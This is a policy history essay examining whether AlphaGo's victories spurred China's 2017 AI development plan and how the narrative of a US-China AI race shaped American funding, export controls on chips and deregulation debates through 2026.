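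At Tsinghua University in Beijing, as many as 120 students were coming to a machine-learning course with 60 places. Minlie Huang, who taught there, expected the Wuzhen event to start a new round of discussion about AI in China. He wanted more long-term basic research and less rushing into whatever application was popular. He also pointed out that AI was still far from mastering language.

### How the People's Liberation Army read the match

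The People's Liberation Army (PLA) drew the most ambitious conclusions from the match. On 2 April 2016, eighteen days after the last game in Seoul, the journal *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on AlphaGo's match and what it meant for military command and decision-making. Kania reports that the match led to several high-level seminars and seems to have "captured the PLA's imagination". She finds it striking that the PLA, which had usually learned from other countries' wars, was now learning from a game.

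The PLA had some reason to take a game seriously. Kania explains in *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* that the PLA relies heavily on simulations and war games to work out how to fight. The Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* adds that Chinese strategists saw Go as comparable to a war game, and concluded from AlphaGo that a machine could invent better tactics than a human player. This partly inspired the PLA's later work on AI for war games, where a smarter simulated enemy would make exercises more realistic.

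Chinese officers fitted AlphaGo into a theory of how war changes. They call today's warfare "informatized", meaning that it depends on computers and information networks, and expect "intelligentized" warfare to follow, in which AI will be critical to military power. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, predicted a "profound military revolution". AI would control swarms of drones, sort intelligence and help commanders make decisions. This theory is a version of the electricity claim, since it predicts that armed forces without AI will fall behind and doesn't require superintelligence.

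Some PLA writers went further and predicted a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human thought. Requiring a person to approve each decision would then slow an army down, which would give commanders a reason to let machines decide. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) thinks the PLA might be more willing than the American armed forces to do this, although the PLA probably also worries about keeping such systems under control.

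She cautions that her research uses published Chinese sources, that the PLA did not appear to have a formal AI strategy in 2017, and that its officers probably disagreed with one another. AlphaGo was also only one of several influences on the PLA, which was studying American military programmes closely and feared that a "generational gap" would open between the two forces. Still, the workshop and seminars show that military professionals paid attention to the match very early, which is better evidence of a serious reaction than viewing figures are.

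### What Go can tell a general

The comparison between Go and war is partly valid. Go has far too many possibilities to calculate, so a player needs judgment as well as calculation, and AlphaGo found good moves that centuries of experts had overlooked. Google said that the underlying learning methods were general-purpose and hoped to use them on other problems, but each part of AlphaGo depended on features of Go that war doesn't have.

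Go is a game of perfect information, meaning that both players can see everything that matters. AlphaGo's networks took in the whole board at every turn. A military commander, by contrast, has to guess where many of the enemy's forces are, and the enemy tries to make that guess wrong.

AlphaGo's tree search could simulate thousands of continuations because the rules of Go specify exactly which moves are legal and what each does to the board. In war, an order may arrive late, a weapon may fail, a third country may join in, and both sides act at the same time. An opponent can also do something that nobody had listed as a possible move.

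AlphaGo's value network had to be trained on 30 million separate games before it could evaluate new positions well instead of memorising old ones, and the training relied on every game having an undisputed winner. There have been far fewer wars, they were fought with different weapons for different purposes, and historians still disagree about who won some of them.

The matches also provide little evidence about the idea of a battlefield singularity, which concerns speed. Ke Jie and AlphaGo each had three hours for their moves, and AlphaGo won because it played better. If a machine makes worse decisions than a human, deciding faster might only cause it to lose a battle sooner.

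The PLA could try to make up for the shortage of wars by training AI in simulations, which can run as many battles as needed. This is useful for problems that people understand well enough to simulate accurately, such as moving supplies or intercepting a missile. To simulate a whole war, people first have to assume how well untested weapons work and how long the other side will keep fighting. An AI trained in that simulation would learn to win under those assumptions, and it could become extremely good at exploiting a false one.

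## Did AlphaGo cause China's 2017 AI plan, and did the plan declare a race?

Less than two months after Ke Jie lost his last game in Wuzhen, China's cabinet, the State Council, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In the popular account, AlphaGo was China's Sputnik and the plan was the mobilisation that followed. That account is right only if the matches led the Chinese state to do something it would not otherwise have done. Some foreign journalists also presented the plan as a challenge to the United States, which is easier to check because it is a claim about what the document contains.

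### Three stages to 2030

Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published an English translation of the whole plan, *Full Translation*, within two weeks of its release. The State Council set out three stages, with output targets for the AI industry and for related industries such as smart vehicles and robots.

| By | Aim | AI industry (renminbi) | Related industries (renminbi) |
|---|---|---|---|
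| 2020 | Keep level with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion ($23 billion) | over 1 trillion ($151 billion) |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | over 400 billion ($60 billion) | over 5 trillion ($754 billion) |
| 2030 | Lead the world in theory, technology and use, and be its main centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion ($151 billion) | over 10 trillion ($1.5 trillion) |

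The dollar figures use the exchange rate in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018). Ding calculates that the 2020 target meant a tenfold increase in three years, so the industry would have to more than double every year. After 2020, the targets require growth of only about 20 per cent a year. Planners might well expect a new industry to grow quickly from a small base and then more slowly. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion in the 2020s would be unlikely to choose these targets.

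The plan's language is openly competitive. In the opening paragraph, the State Council lists building China's "first-mover advantage" in AI among the plan's purposes, and it repeats the phrase in the basic principles. It calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and writes that the major developed countries are using it to strengthen their economies and protect their national security. It concludes that China must also take the initiative and should occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology by 2030.

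The State Council also wanted AI to strengthen national defence. One of the plan's six groups of tasks concerns "military-civilian integration", meaning that civilian laboratories and the armed forces should share research, standards and facilities. AI was to support commanders' decisions, defence equipment and war-gaming (literally "military deduction"). The inclusion of war-gaming fits the PLA's interest in AlphaGo. But the plan covers this group of tasks in a single paragraph, without naming a weapon or giving a budget.

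Most of the plan is about civilian life. The State Council wanted AI in hospitals, farms, courts, schools, traffic control and elderly care. It also wanted AI for surveillance, and said AI would have an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability, partly because it could detect changes in the mood of groups early enough for the authorities to respond.

The State Council claimed that China ranked second in the world for scientific papers and patents on AI, and led in recognising speech and images. But it admitted that China still lagged behind developed countries overall, lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, was behind in high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

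### An "AI war"?

The translation doesn't mention AlphaGo, Google, the game of Go, the United States or any other foreign country. Nor does it use the words "race", "AGI" or "superintelligence". It uses the phrase "super intelligent computing" once, for large computing facilities for AI. It comes closest to setting a goal of superhuman AI in a passage on "hybrid" intelligence, in which people and machines work together. In that passage, the State Council hopes for learning and reflection that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels".

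The Chinese original may come slightly closer to mentioning AGI than the translation does. The translation lists "common AI data models" among its research topics, and "common" may translate *tongyong*, which can also mean "general" and is part of the Chinese term for AGI. Even if the original uses this word, general AI would be one topic among dozens, with no target or date.

The plan doesn't mention AlphaGo, but this means little. After the ban on live coverage of the Ke Jie match, a cabinet document crediting Google's program would have been surprising. The absence of superintelligence matters more, because the State Council wrote the plan to direct ministries, provinces and companies, and it couldn't direct them towards a goal it didn't mention.

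Axios headlined its story on the plan *China declares AI war with U.S.*, but "war" was the headline writer's word. The story itself was milder, reporting that China had declared it would catch up with the United States in AI research by 2020. The plan refers only to "globally advanced levels", but Axios's reading was a reasonable inference because the United States was the most advanced country.

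In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Li Meng, the vice minister of science and technology, denied that the plan was aimed at challenging the international status of "certain countries". A government would probably say this whatever it intended. The plan's provisions on foreigners are better evidence, and they are mixed. The State Council invited foreign AI companies to open research centres in China, favoured open-source software and promised to help govern AI internationally, but it also encouraged Chinese companies to buy foreign ones.

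The State Council announced that China would compete in AI and meant to lead. That is a version of the electricity claim, but it doesn't declare a race to AGI or superintelligence. Being the world's main centre of innovation is also an odd finishing line, because a country can reach that position and lose it the next year.

### The translators disagree

The plan's translators read it in three different ways and published their readings side by side. In the first part of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers argued that the plan is "not a moonshot", because it lacks an objective as clear and simple as sending someone to the moon and back. It reminded him more of a child's list for Santa, with many wishes and little idea of how to fulfil them except by spending money. He thought some passages were there only to soothe officials whose consent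 the drafters needed. He also thought it a mistake to see the plan as a ploy for world domination, since its main concerns were domestic problems such as the rising cost of health care in an ageing country. But he did not dismiss it, because drafting such a document uses up political capital and considerable money would follow.

Paul Triolo and Graham Webster focused on the officials behind the plan and what leading in AI would mean. A Chinese company, for example, might build the world's best language software for Chinese speakers but be unable to sell it in any other language. They expected private companies to make China a leader in several uses of AI by 2030, perhaps without much help from the government. Elsa Kania took the ambition more seriously. She pointed to the plan's detailed research agenda and funding, and thought China might surpass the United States.

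These readings conflict less than they seem to. Creemers described how Chinese officials write plans, while Kania described what they might achieve if they carried this one out. Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, sided more with Creemers and called the strategy "old-school central planning" with a futuristic twist. *AI Policy and China*, from the translators' project DigiChina, later suggested that even the drafters might admit their targets were educated guesses.

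Ding's study supports the less dramatic reading. He found that ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments were pursuing their own interests, and that China might define "winning" differently from the United States. He also built an index of each country's share of the world's AI capabilities, using measures of hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only in data, and would have matched the US score only if data counted more than four times as much as each other factor. Ding called the index a first estimate based on imperfect measures, but it is consistent with the State Council's admission that China was behind.

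### Two unnamed professors

The claim that AlphaGo prompted the plan goes back mainly to two anonymous professors in the New York Times. Mozur and Markoff (2017) first cited them in *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?*, published on 27 May 2017, the day of Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo. Based on their account, the article reported that China was preparing a national AI effort that would probably cost billions of dollars. The professors had advised on the effort and wouldn't give their names because it was still secret.

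On 20 July, the New York Times' *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030* cited two professors who had consulted with the government, presumably the same two as before. Both said that Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016 had had a profound impact on Chinese politicians. The article then mentioned Ke Jie's defeat, followed by the comparison that made the article famous. It reported the professors as saying that "the event", as "a sort of Sputnik moment", had opened the way for new money. It is unclear which match "the event" was and, because the sentence is a paraphrase, whether either professor mentioned Sputnik. The newspaper itself called AlphaGo "one of the greatest impetuses" for the plan, which implies that there were others.

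Other accounts soon dropped these qualifications. Quartz and Axios repeated the claim within days, both crediting the Times. By 3 August, an article on the CNAS website (2017) said that the two professors had helped to shape the plan itself. In 2018 Ding wrote that they had described officials immediately reconsidering China's AI strategy, a stronger claim than any the Times had attributed to them. Gregory Allen's article for the Council on Foreign Relations stated as fact that the 2016 match was China's Sputnik moment. At least four of these five accounts rest on the same two anonymous professors and so are not independent evidence.

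Their testimony could still be accurate, since they had talked to officials and most people who repeated their story had not. But as AI researchers, or at least advisers on AI, they stood to benefit from describing it as a national emergency, and an outsider can't check which politicians they met.

Zha Hongbin, a professor of machine learning at Peking University, is a better source because he gave his name. He told Mozur and Markoff that after AlphaGo the government's discussions became "much wider and more concrete", and that the government soon created a project on brain-inspired computing. Their article appeared on the last day of the Wuzhen match, so he must have meant the earlier victory. His claim is also more modest, because it implies that the discussions had begun before that victory.

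### Kai-Fu Lee and Graham Allison

Kai-Fu Lee did more than anyone to popularise the story with *AI Superpowers* in 2018. He writes that China fell into an "artificial intelligence fever" overnight after the Seoul match, but that the excitement did not quite rival the American reaction to Sputnik. He says AlphaGo lit a fire under China's "technology community" and notes that the government issued its plan less than two months after Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo. He doesn't say that the match caused the plan, though most readers will assume it did.

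Others made the connection explicit. The Asia Society's magazine introduced an extract from the book by saying the Ke Jie match had catalysed Beijing's rush to catch up. A Star Tribune review dated China's Sputnik moment to 27 May 2017.

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, went further in 2020. Their Belfer Center paper, *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, traces the start of China's engagement with AI to Xi Jinping's "personal reaction" to the defeat of the world's Go champion. Xi supposedly declared that China had to lead in this technology and then set the targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030.

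Allison and Schmidt seem to credit this story to Lee's book, but Lee doesn't mention Xi in the book's published extract on AlphaGo and the plan. Their footnote cites Ding's testimony to a US government commission, which supports only the targets. They don't say when Xi reacted, who was with him or what he said. The essay also gives two dates for Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo, first 2016, which is correct, and later 2017.

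There is little other evidence about Xi. He probably did approve the plan, since a national strategy this large would be unlikely to go ahead against his wishes, and the body in charge of it was one of the groups through which he exercises power, according to Triolo and Webster. According to a notice from Fudan University in Shanghai, "the governor of China" had approved the idea of an AI project by September 2016. The phrase is presumably a clumsy translation of "national leader", which could mean Xi, Premier Li Keqiang or another senior official. The notice doesn't mention Go. In October 2017, Xi told the Communist Party's congress that AI could raise economic productivity, according to Ding. Xi may have reacted personally to AlphaGo, but there is no good evidence that he did.

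### What was already under way

Ding lists several government plans for AI that preceded the one of July 2017. In 2015 the government launched Internet Plus to modernise the economy through the internet. In 2016 four agencies issued a three-year plan for AI, which aimed for a market worth hundreds of billions of renminbi. The 2017 plan's target of 150 billion renminbi by 2020 was therefore not much more ambitious, although the two documents may have measured different things. A third document, which applied the national five-year plan to new industries, listed AI sixth among 69 major tasks for the central government.

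The same Fudan University notice, *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), reports that the Chinese Academy of Engineering met on 1 September 2016 to set up the expert committee for "Artificial Intelligent Project 2.0". The science ministry had commissioned the Academy to draw up a medium- and long-term strategy that would support leadership in AI by 2030. The central ambition of the 2017 plan therefore existed almost nine months before Ke Jie played AlphaGo in Wuzhen.

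| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | China launches Internet Plus |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| July 2016 | China announces 15 scientific "megaprojects" for 2030, none of them devoted to AI |
| 1 September 2016 | The Academy of Engineering begins work on an AI strategy to 2030 |
| October 2016 | The Obama White House publishes reports on AI |
| February 2017 | China adds "AI 2.0" as the 16th megaproject |
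| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 8 July 2017 | The State Council completes the plan |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council releases the plan |

The State Council completed the plan six weeks after Ke's last game. Officials had time to add a paragraph or hurry the final approval, but hardly enough to write a document with eight fields of basic research, targets for three dates and tasks for most of the government, and then get every ministry concerned to agree to it. Much of the work was already done. The State Council put the AI megaproject at the centre of its research programme and arranged existing projects around it. The professors who told Mozur and Markoff about the coming national effort had also advised on it before the match ended. Local governments were moving ahead too, and in June Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund.

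The match against Ke Jie therefore can't explain why China drafted the plan, and the *Star Tribune*'s date for the Sputnik moment is wrong if "Sputnik moment" means the event that prompted the plan.

The 2016 match, however, ended five and a half months before the Academy's meeting, about as long as a government might need to notice an event, discuss it and commission a strategy. China's list of megaprojects also suggests that something changed that year. In July 2016 the list included a neuroscience project, but AI had no project of its own. By September the Academy was working on an AI strategy, and by February 2017 AI had become a megaproject, a status that brings substantial funding. AlphaGo could be part of the reason for this change.

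But the list is evidence against the idea that AlphaGo changed policy at once. The government published it four months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and it left AI out. Officials had probably settled most of the list before the match, so the omission doesn't prove that they were unimpressed, but it does suggest that they felt no great urgency. By comparison, the United States created ARPA within about four months of Sputnik.

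People close to the plan may date its origins even earlier. *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, by Wu, Lu and colleagues, gives the plan's dates as 2015 to 2030. Their co-author Pan Yunhe, of the Academy of Engineering, has headed the plan's advisory committee since November 2017. The dates are only a hint that the work began before AlphaGo was famous, because Wu and colleagues may simply have matched them to the five-year plans.

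AlphaGo appears in the scientific literature around the plan. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, a paper that shares the megaproject's name, cites DeepMind's 2016 article on AlphaGo as its third reference. The first two are a count of technology companies buying AI start-ups and an article on Watson, an IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Researchers were clearly thinking about AlphaGo, but also about American companies' spending.

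The plan's research agenda has even less to do with Go. The translation lists "deep intensive learning" as one of nine topics under one of the plan's eight fields of theory. This is probably a mistranslation of deep reinforcement learning, the method that helped AlphaGo improve. AlphaGo may have made AI more important in Beijing, but it seems to have had little influence on what the State Council wanted researchers to study.

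### Other reasons for a plan

The Obama White House published its reports on AI in October 2016, and one of them, a 58-page paper, put unclassified federal spending on AI research at about a billion dollars a year. Ding finds evidence that China used American AI strategy especially as a reference point for its own. He suggests that China may see AI partly as a contest between two countries, or that the United States may be able to influence what China does. The reports came too late to explain the Academy's September meeting, but early enough to affect the megaproject decision and the final text. The State Council complained that developed countries were issuing AI plans and trying to seize the initiative, a description that fits these reports better than a game of Go.

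Chinese leaders kept hearing about foreign strategies after the plan came out. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* translates a 2018 lecture to the national legislature, whose speaker said the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Russia had all drawn up national AI strategies. Russia did not yet have one, which suggests that Beijing could overestimate its rivals' progress, as Washington did in 1957.

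American military policy may have mattered too. In 2014 the Pentagon began its Third Offset strategy to keep its military advantage through technologies such as robotics and AI. The PLA was following such programmes, and the strategy predates every Chinese plan in the table, so it could have influenced any of them. But fear of American weapons would account for the 2017 plan's paragraph on the military much better than for its pages on farms, courts and care homes.

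The economy is a better explanation for most of the plan. Ding concludes that economic benefit was the "primary, immediate driving force" behind China's development of AI. Growth was slowing, the population was ageing, and the State Council wrote that China needed AI to give the economy new momentum. The South China Morning Post's *World dominance in three steps* cites a forecast by the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI could generate up to 26 per cent of China's GDP by 2030, which would make China the biggest winner in the world. The forecast appeared in June 2017, too late to have inspired the plan, and consultants have an incentive to publish large estimates. But it shows what people in business and government were hearing at the time. Private investment in AI had also grown before the State Council acted. By a count Ding cites, more AI companies started up in China between 2014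 and 2016 than in all earlier years combined. CNAS's *China's AI Dreams* (2018) adds that the plan "came as little surprise", because Chinese leaders had been promoting innovation for years.

Economic need doesn't explain why the plan appeared in 2017 rather than 2015 or 2019, or why the science ministry was in charge of it. Triolo and Webster think the ministry was losing influence and used AI to stay relevant. The ministry had commissioned the Academy's strategy, and the plan gave it a new office to manage the work. It also had a strong rival for control of AI policy in the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful economic planning ministry that had been involved in the three-year AI plan of 2016. The Academy benefited too. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists Pan and 16 other members of China's two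 national academies among the committee's 27 members.

AlphaGo would have helped these officials and scientists make their case. An official who wanted money for AI no longer had to explain neural networks to a minister, because the minister had probably heard about the match in Seoul. Stewart McClure had used Sputnik in the same way to help his education bill through Congress. This would reconcile the professors' testimony with the earlier plans. AlphaGo could have had a profound impact on politicians, as the professors said, even if it mostly helped other people win an argument they had already started.

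On this evidence, China would very probably have produced a national AI plan without AlphaGo. The 2016 match may have brought the plan forward or made it larger, but nobody has shown by how much. The best evidence would be the science ministry's 2016 papers commissioning the Academy and any drafts from before March of that year. AlphaGo played a small part if a strategy to lead the world by 2030 was already circulating before Lee Sedol's defeat, but the two professors were right if the first draft dates from that summer and opens with the match.

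## How did the idea of an AI race with China take hold in Washington?

Within weeks of China's 2017 plan, American writers were using the story of AlphaGo to warn their own country. They argued that AlphaGo had shocked China into mobilising, so the United States had to mobilise too. Over the next nine years, officials used that warning to defend very different policies, including restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and a decision to sell more of them.

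### Calls for an American Sputnik moment

On 3 August 2017, two weeks after the plan came out, The Verge's *China and the US are battling* (2017) described AlphaGo as a possible second Sputnik, this time as a wake-up call for China. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told the website that AI was a "two-horse race" and that China had everything it needed to take the lead.

Allen used this to demand more funding. He thought China would probably dominate AI and its military uses unless American policy changed massively, and he complained that the Trump administration's budget cut the National Science Foundation's AI funding by 10 per cent. He compared China's AI strategy to its 2014 semiconductor plan, which eventually received $150 billion over ten years. He also wrote that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2025, although the AI strategy set the date at 2030.

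Allen accepted that China was still behind overall, and he wanted Americans to mobilise while they were ahead. In 1957 they had mobilised because they believed a rival had overtaken them. His aim was reasonable, but harder to achieve without such a shock. He feared that only a real Sputnik moment would persuade the armed forces and the technology industry, and that it would probably come too late.

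His article began with a recent speech by Eric Schmidt, who had told national security officials that America's unchallenged lead in technology was over. Schmidt was then chairman of Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind. DeepMind had built AlphaGo, the program that had supposedly spurred China to compete in AI.

Companies soon began using the argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 investigation, collects early examples. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS sponsored an article in The Atlantic that compared the contest to the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared before the Senate after a scandal over the company's handling of personal data and warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make Americans fall behind their Chinese competitors. In 2019 the defence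 secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The plan China published in 2017 doesn't mention AGI, at least in translation. A secret project might have existed, but nobody seems to have produced evidence of one.

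Some researchers objected almost at once to describing AI as a race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) examined the dangers of this language and looked for alternatives that would encourage collaboration.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise it and the president. In its 2021 final report, the commission warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal money for AI research, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. These could all be sensible precautions against losing ground to a rival, even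 if nobody ever builds superintelligence.

The commission wanted a fivefold increase in AI funding, but the Pentagon's request only slightly more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The commission probably had more influence on export controls, partly because its people moved into government. Transformer, citing a WIRED report, traces much of the work on those controls to a few officials who had overlapped at the White House science office and at CSET, a Washington think tank. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at the commission.

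### Chips as a chokepoint

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) says the purpose was to limit China's access to processors that could support advanced AI and military uses. Earlier restrictions had applied to particular companies. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the new ones as a decisive shift because they targeted the computing power behind the most capable AI systems. The government added more restrictions in 2023 and 2024.

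Transformer attributes this strategy partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. That explanation fits the later restrictions better than the first ones, which BIS imposed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By Transformer's own account, senior officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after that release. They came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would win a decisive strategic advantage. In January 2025 two Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they had had with President Biden's top officials "came back to China". Those remarks are consistent with the policy, although the officials spoke anonymously and had a record to defend as they prepared to leave office.

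The restrictions made AI development in China more expensive and less predictable but didn't stop it. DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with the American rules, and saved computing power through more efficient models and software. Some Chinese companies may also have used chips that the United States bars from export to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips.

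Whether export controls worked depends on their goal. They did not keep China far from the frontier, since Chinese open models were only months behind the best American ones in 2026. But the United States kept its large lead in AI computing power, and the controls presumably contributed to that, though American companies were also spending far more than Chinese ones.

### A "Manhattan Project-like program"

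In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, went much further than Schmidt's commission. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Such a crash programme makes most sense if the first owner of AGI gains something the second can't get, so the proposal comes close to the domination claim.

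The comparison with the atomic bomb has two weaknesses. An explosion proves that a bomb works, but there is no agreed test for AGI, so the government might not know when its programme had succeeded. The original Manhattan Project also began out of fear that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one.

The next administration relied mainly on private companies. In his first week in office in January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project with OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

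### DeepSeek and a second Sputnik

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The technology investor Marc Andreessen called it a "Sputnik moment". American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value and Nvidia's fell 17 per cent in one day, according to Alice Han's early assessment in Engelsberg Ideas, *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*.

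Investors had a simpler reason to sell than fear of China, though people often cite the fall in share prices to show how frightened Americans were. Investors had assumed that advanced AI would always need enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and DeepSeek seemed to manage with much less. If American companies were about to need fewer chips, that was a reason to sell Nvidia shares whatever an investor thought of China. Energy shares, including those of uranium companies, fell as well.

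Han concluded that R1 didn't appear to be as capable as American models, although DeepSeek had cut costs significantly. R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on three well-known tests of mathematics and programming, and a dollar bought 27 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). But it reportedly did worse in private tests on a range of real-world tasks, and DeepSeek's servers failed under the sudden demand. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026) also calls the technical advances "overstated", though only in passing.

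The comparison with 1957 is loose, because DeepSeek did something that an American company had already done, only more cheaply. This was good evidence that China was close behind and that export controls had not stopped it, but not that it had taken the lead. American Affairs sensibly concludes that the panic showed how complacent Americans had been, since too many of them had believed that Chinese companies could only copy.

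The new Sputnik moment was politically useful straight away. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. David Sacks, then his chief adviser on AI, said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would restrict its own. R1 can hardly have caused the decision, since DeepSeek released it on the day Trump revoked the order. It provided a better justification for a decision already made, as Sputnik had for Stewart McClure's education bill.

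DeepSeek was also a poor argument for deregulation, because it caught up under Chinese regulation. According to American Affairs, China regulates algorithms more actively than the United States does, requiring registries of companies' data and in some cases imposing ethics committees.

Han suggests that historians may decide AlphaGo was the true Sputnik moment, and she calls companies like DeepSeek a product of Chinese fears of American supremacy. But she also reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, first used AI to trade shares and later turned to building models, which ordinary commercial ambition would explain just as well.

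### "Winning the Race"

The Trump administration's AI action plan, published in July 2025 and titled "Winning the Race", opened by stating that the United States was in a race to achieve "global dominance" in AI. The administration planned to remove regulatory barriers, discourage US states from regulating AI, speed up data centre construction and have government departments, especially the Pentagon, buy AI faster. According to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, the reasoning was that whichever country achieves dominance will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages.

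This sounds like the domination claim, but several of Trump's advisers didn't believe that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For David Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which made the race a competition to win customers for American chips, models and software.

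The two meanings of winning lead to opposite policies on chips. Every advanced chip sold to China helps it compete if the aim is to reach AGI first. But if the aim is for the world to depend on American technology, refusing to sell gives Chinese customers a reason to build their own. Companies split the same way. Anthropic wanted tighter controls, while Nvidia called them "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology.

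The sellers won for a time. In 2025 the administration resumed sales to China of Nvidia's H20, which annoyed many of Washington's national security experts, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports. In December, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Under the previous rules, BIS had presumed that it would refuse such sales. From January 2026 it judged them case by case, with conditions:

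- Nvidia could ship to China no more than half as many of the chips as it sold to customers in the United States for use there.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The buyers had to be screened, and eligible H200s passing through the United States were subject to a 25 per cent tariff.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He later pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

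Washington approved chip sales to ten Chinese companies, and in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. But Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese processors and restricted imports, so about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report in Financial Express. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China but didn't explain why, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

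American policy was tightening again by then. Chinese companies that couldn't buy chips could still rent them in other countries, and that same week the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule to prevent this. Suppliers to a data centre anywhere in the world now need a licence if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). According to the official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. "Super intelligence" in the title is the administration's name for AI.

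*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that the repeated loosening of controls suggests the United States has not been racing consistently. This is a reasonable reading, because a government that believed the first country to build superintelligence would dominate all others would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to build it.

### Who promoted the story, and why?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped write the 2017 warning, later went further in the paper "The most dangerous fiction". He concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors may believe it, and others may be exaggerating on purpose. A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* makes a similar argument and adds that the real race to AGI is mostly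 among American companies.

"When the chips are down", a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies used the story of an AI race with China. It was still unpublished in late April. Transformer's investigation is largely based on the paper and adds interviews with specialists on China. The investigation's reporter and Transformer's editor both helped write the paper, so the paper and the investigation shouldn't count as independent findings. The investigation's evidence is mostly public: newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress, companies' submissions to the government, political donations, and officials' previous jobs and investments. It shows fairly well who said what and who stood to gain, but not what they believed or how much the government would have done without them.

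Concern about China alone doesn't easily explain some of the examples. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the action plan and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on AI training material. It is unlikely that national security required everything the company proposed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found similar, though milder, language in the submissions from Google and Anthropic.

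Opponents of AI regulation also used the story. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which Andreessen co-founded, told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws ran advertisements saying that "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Lawfare.

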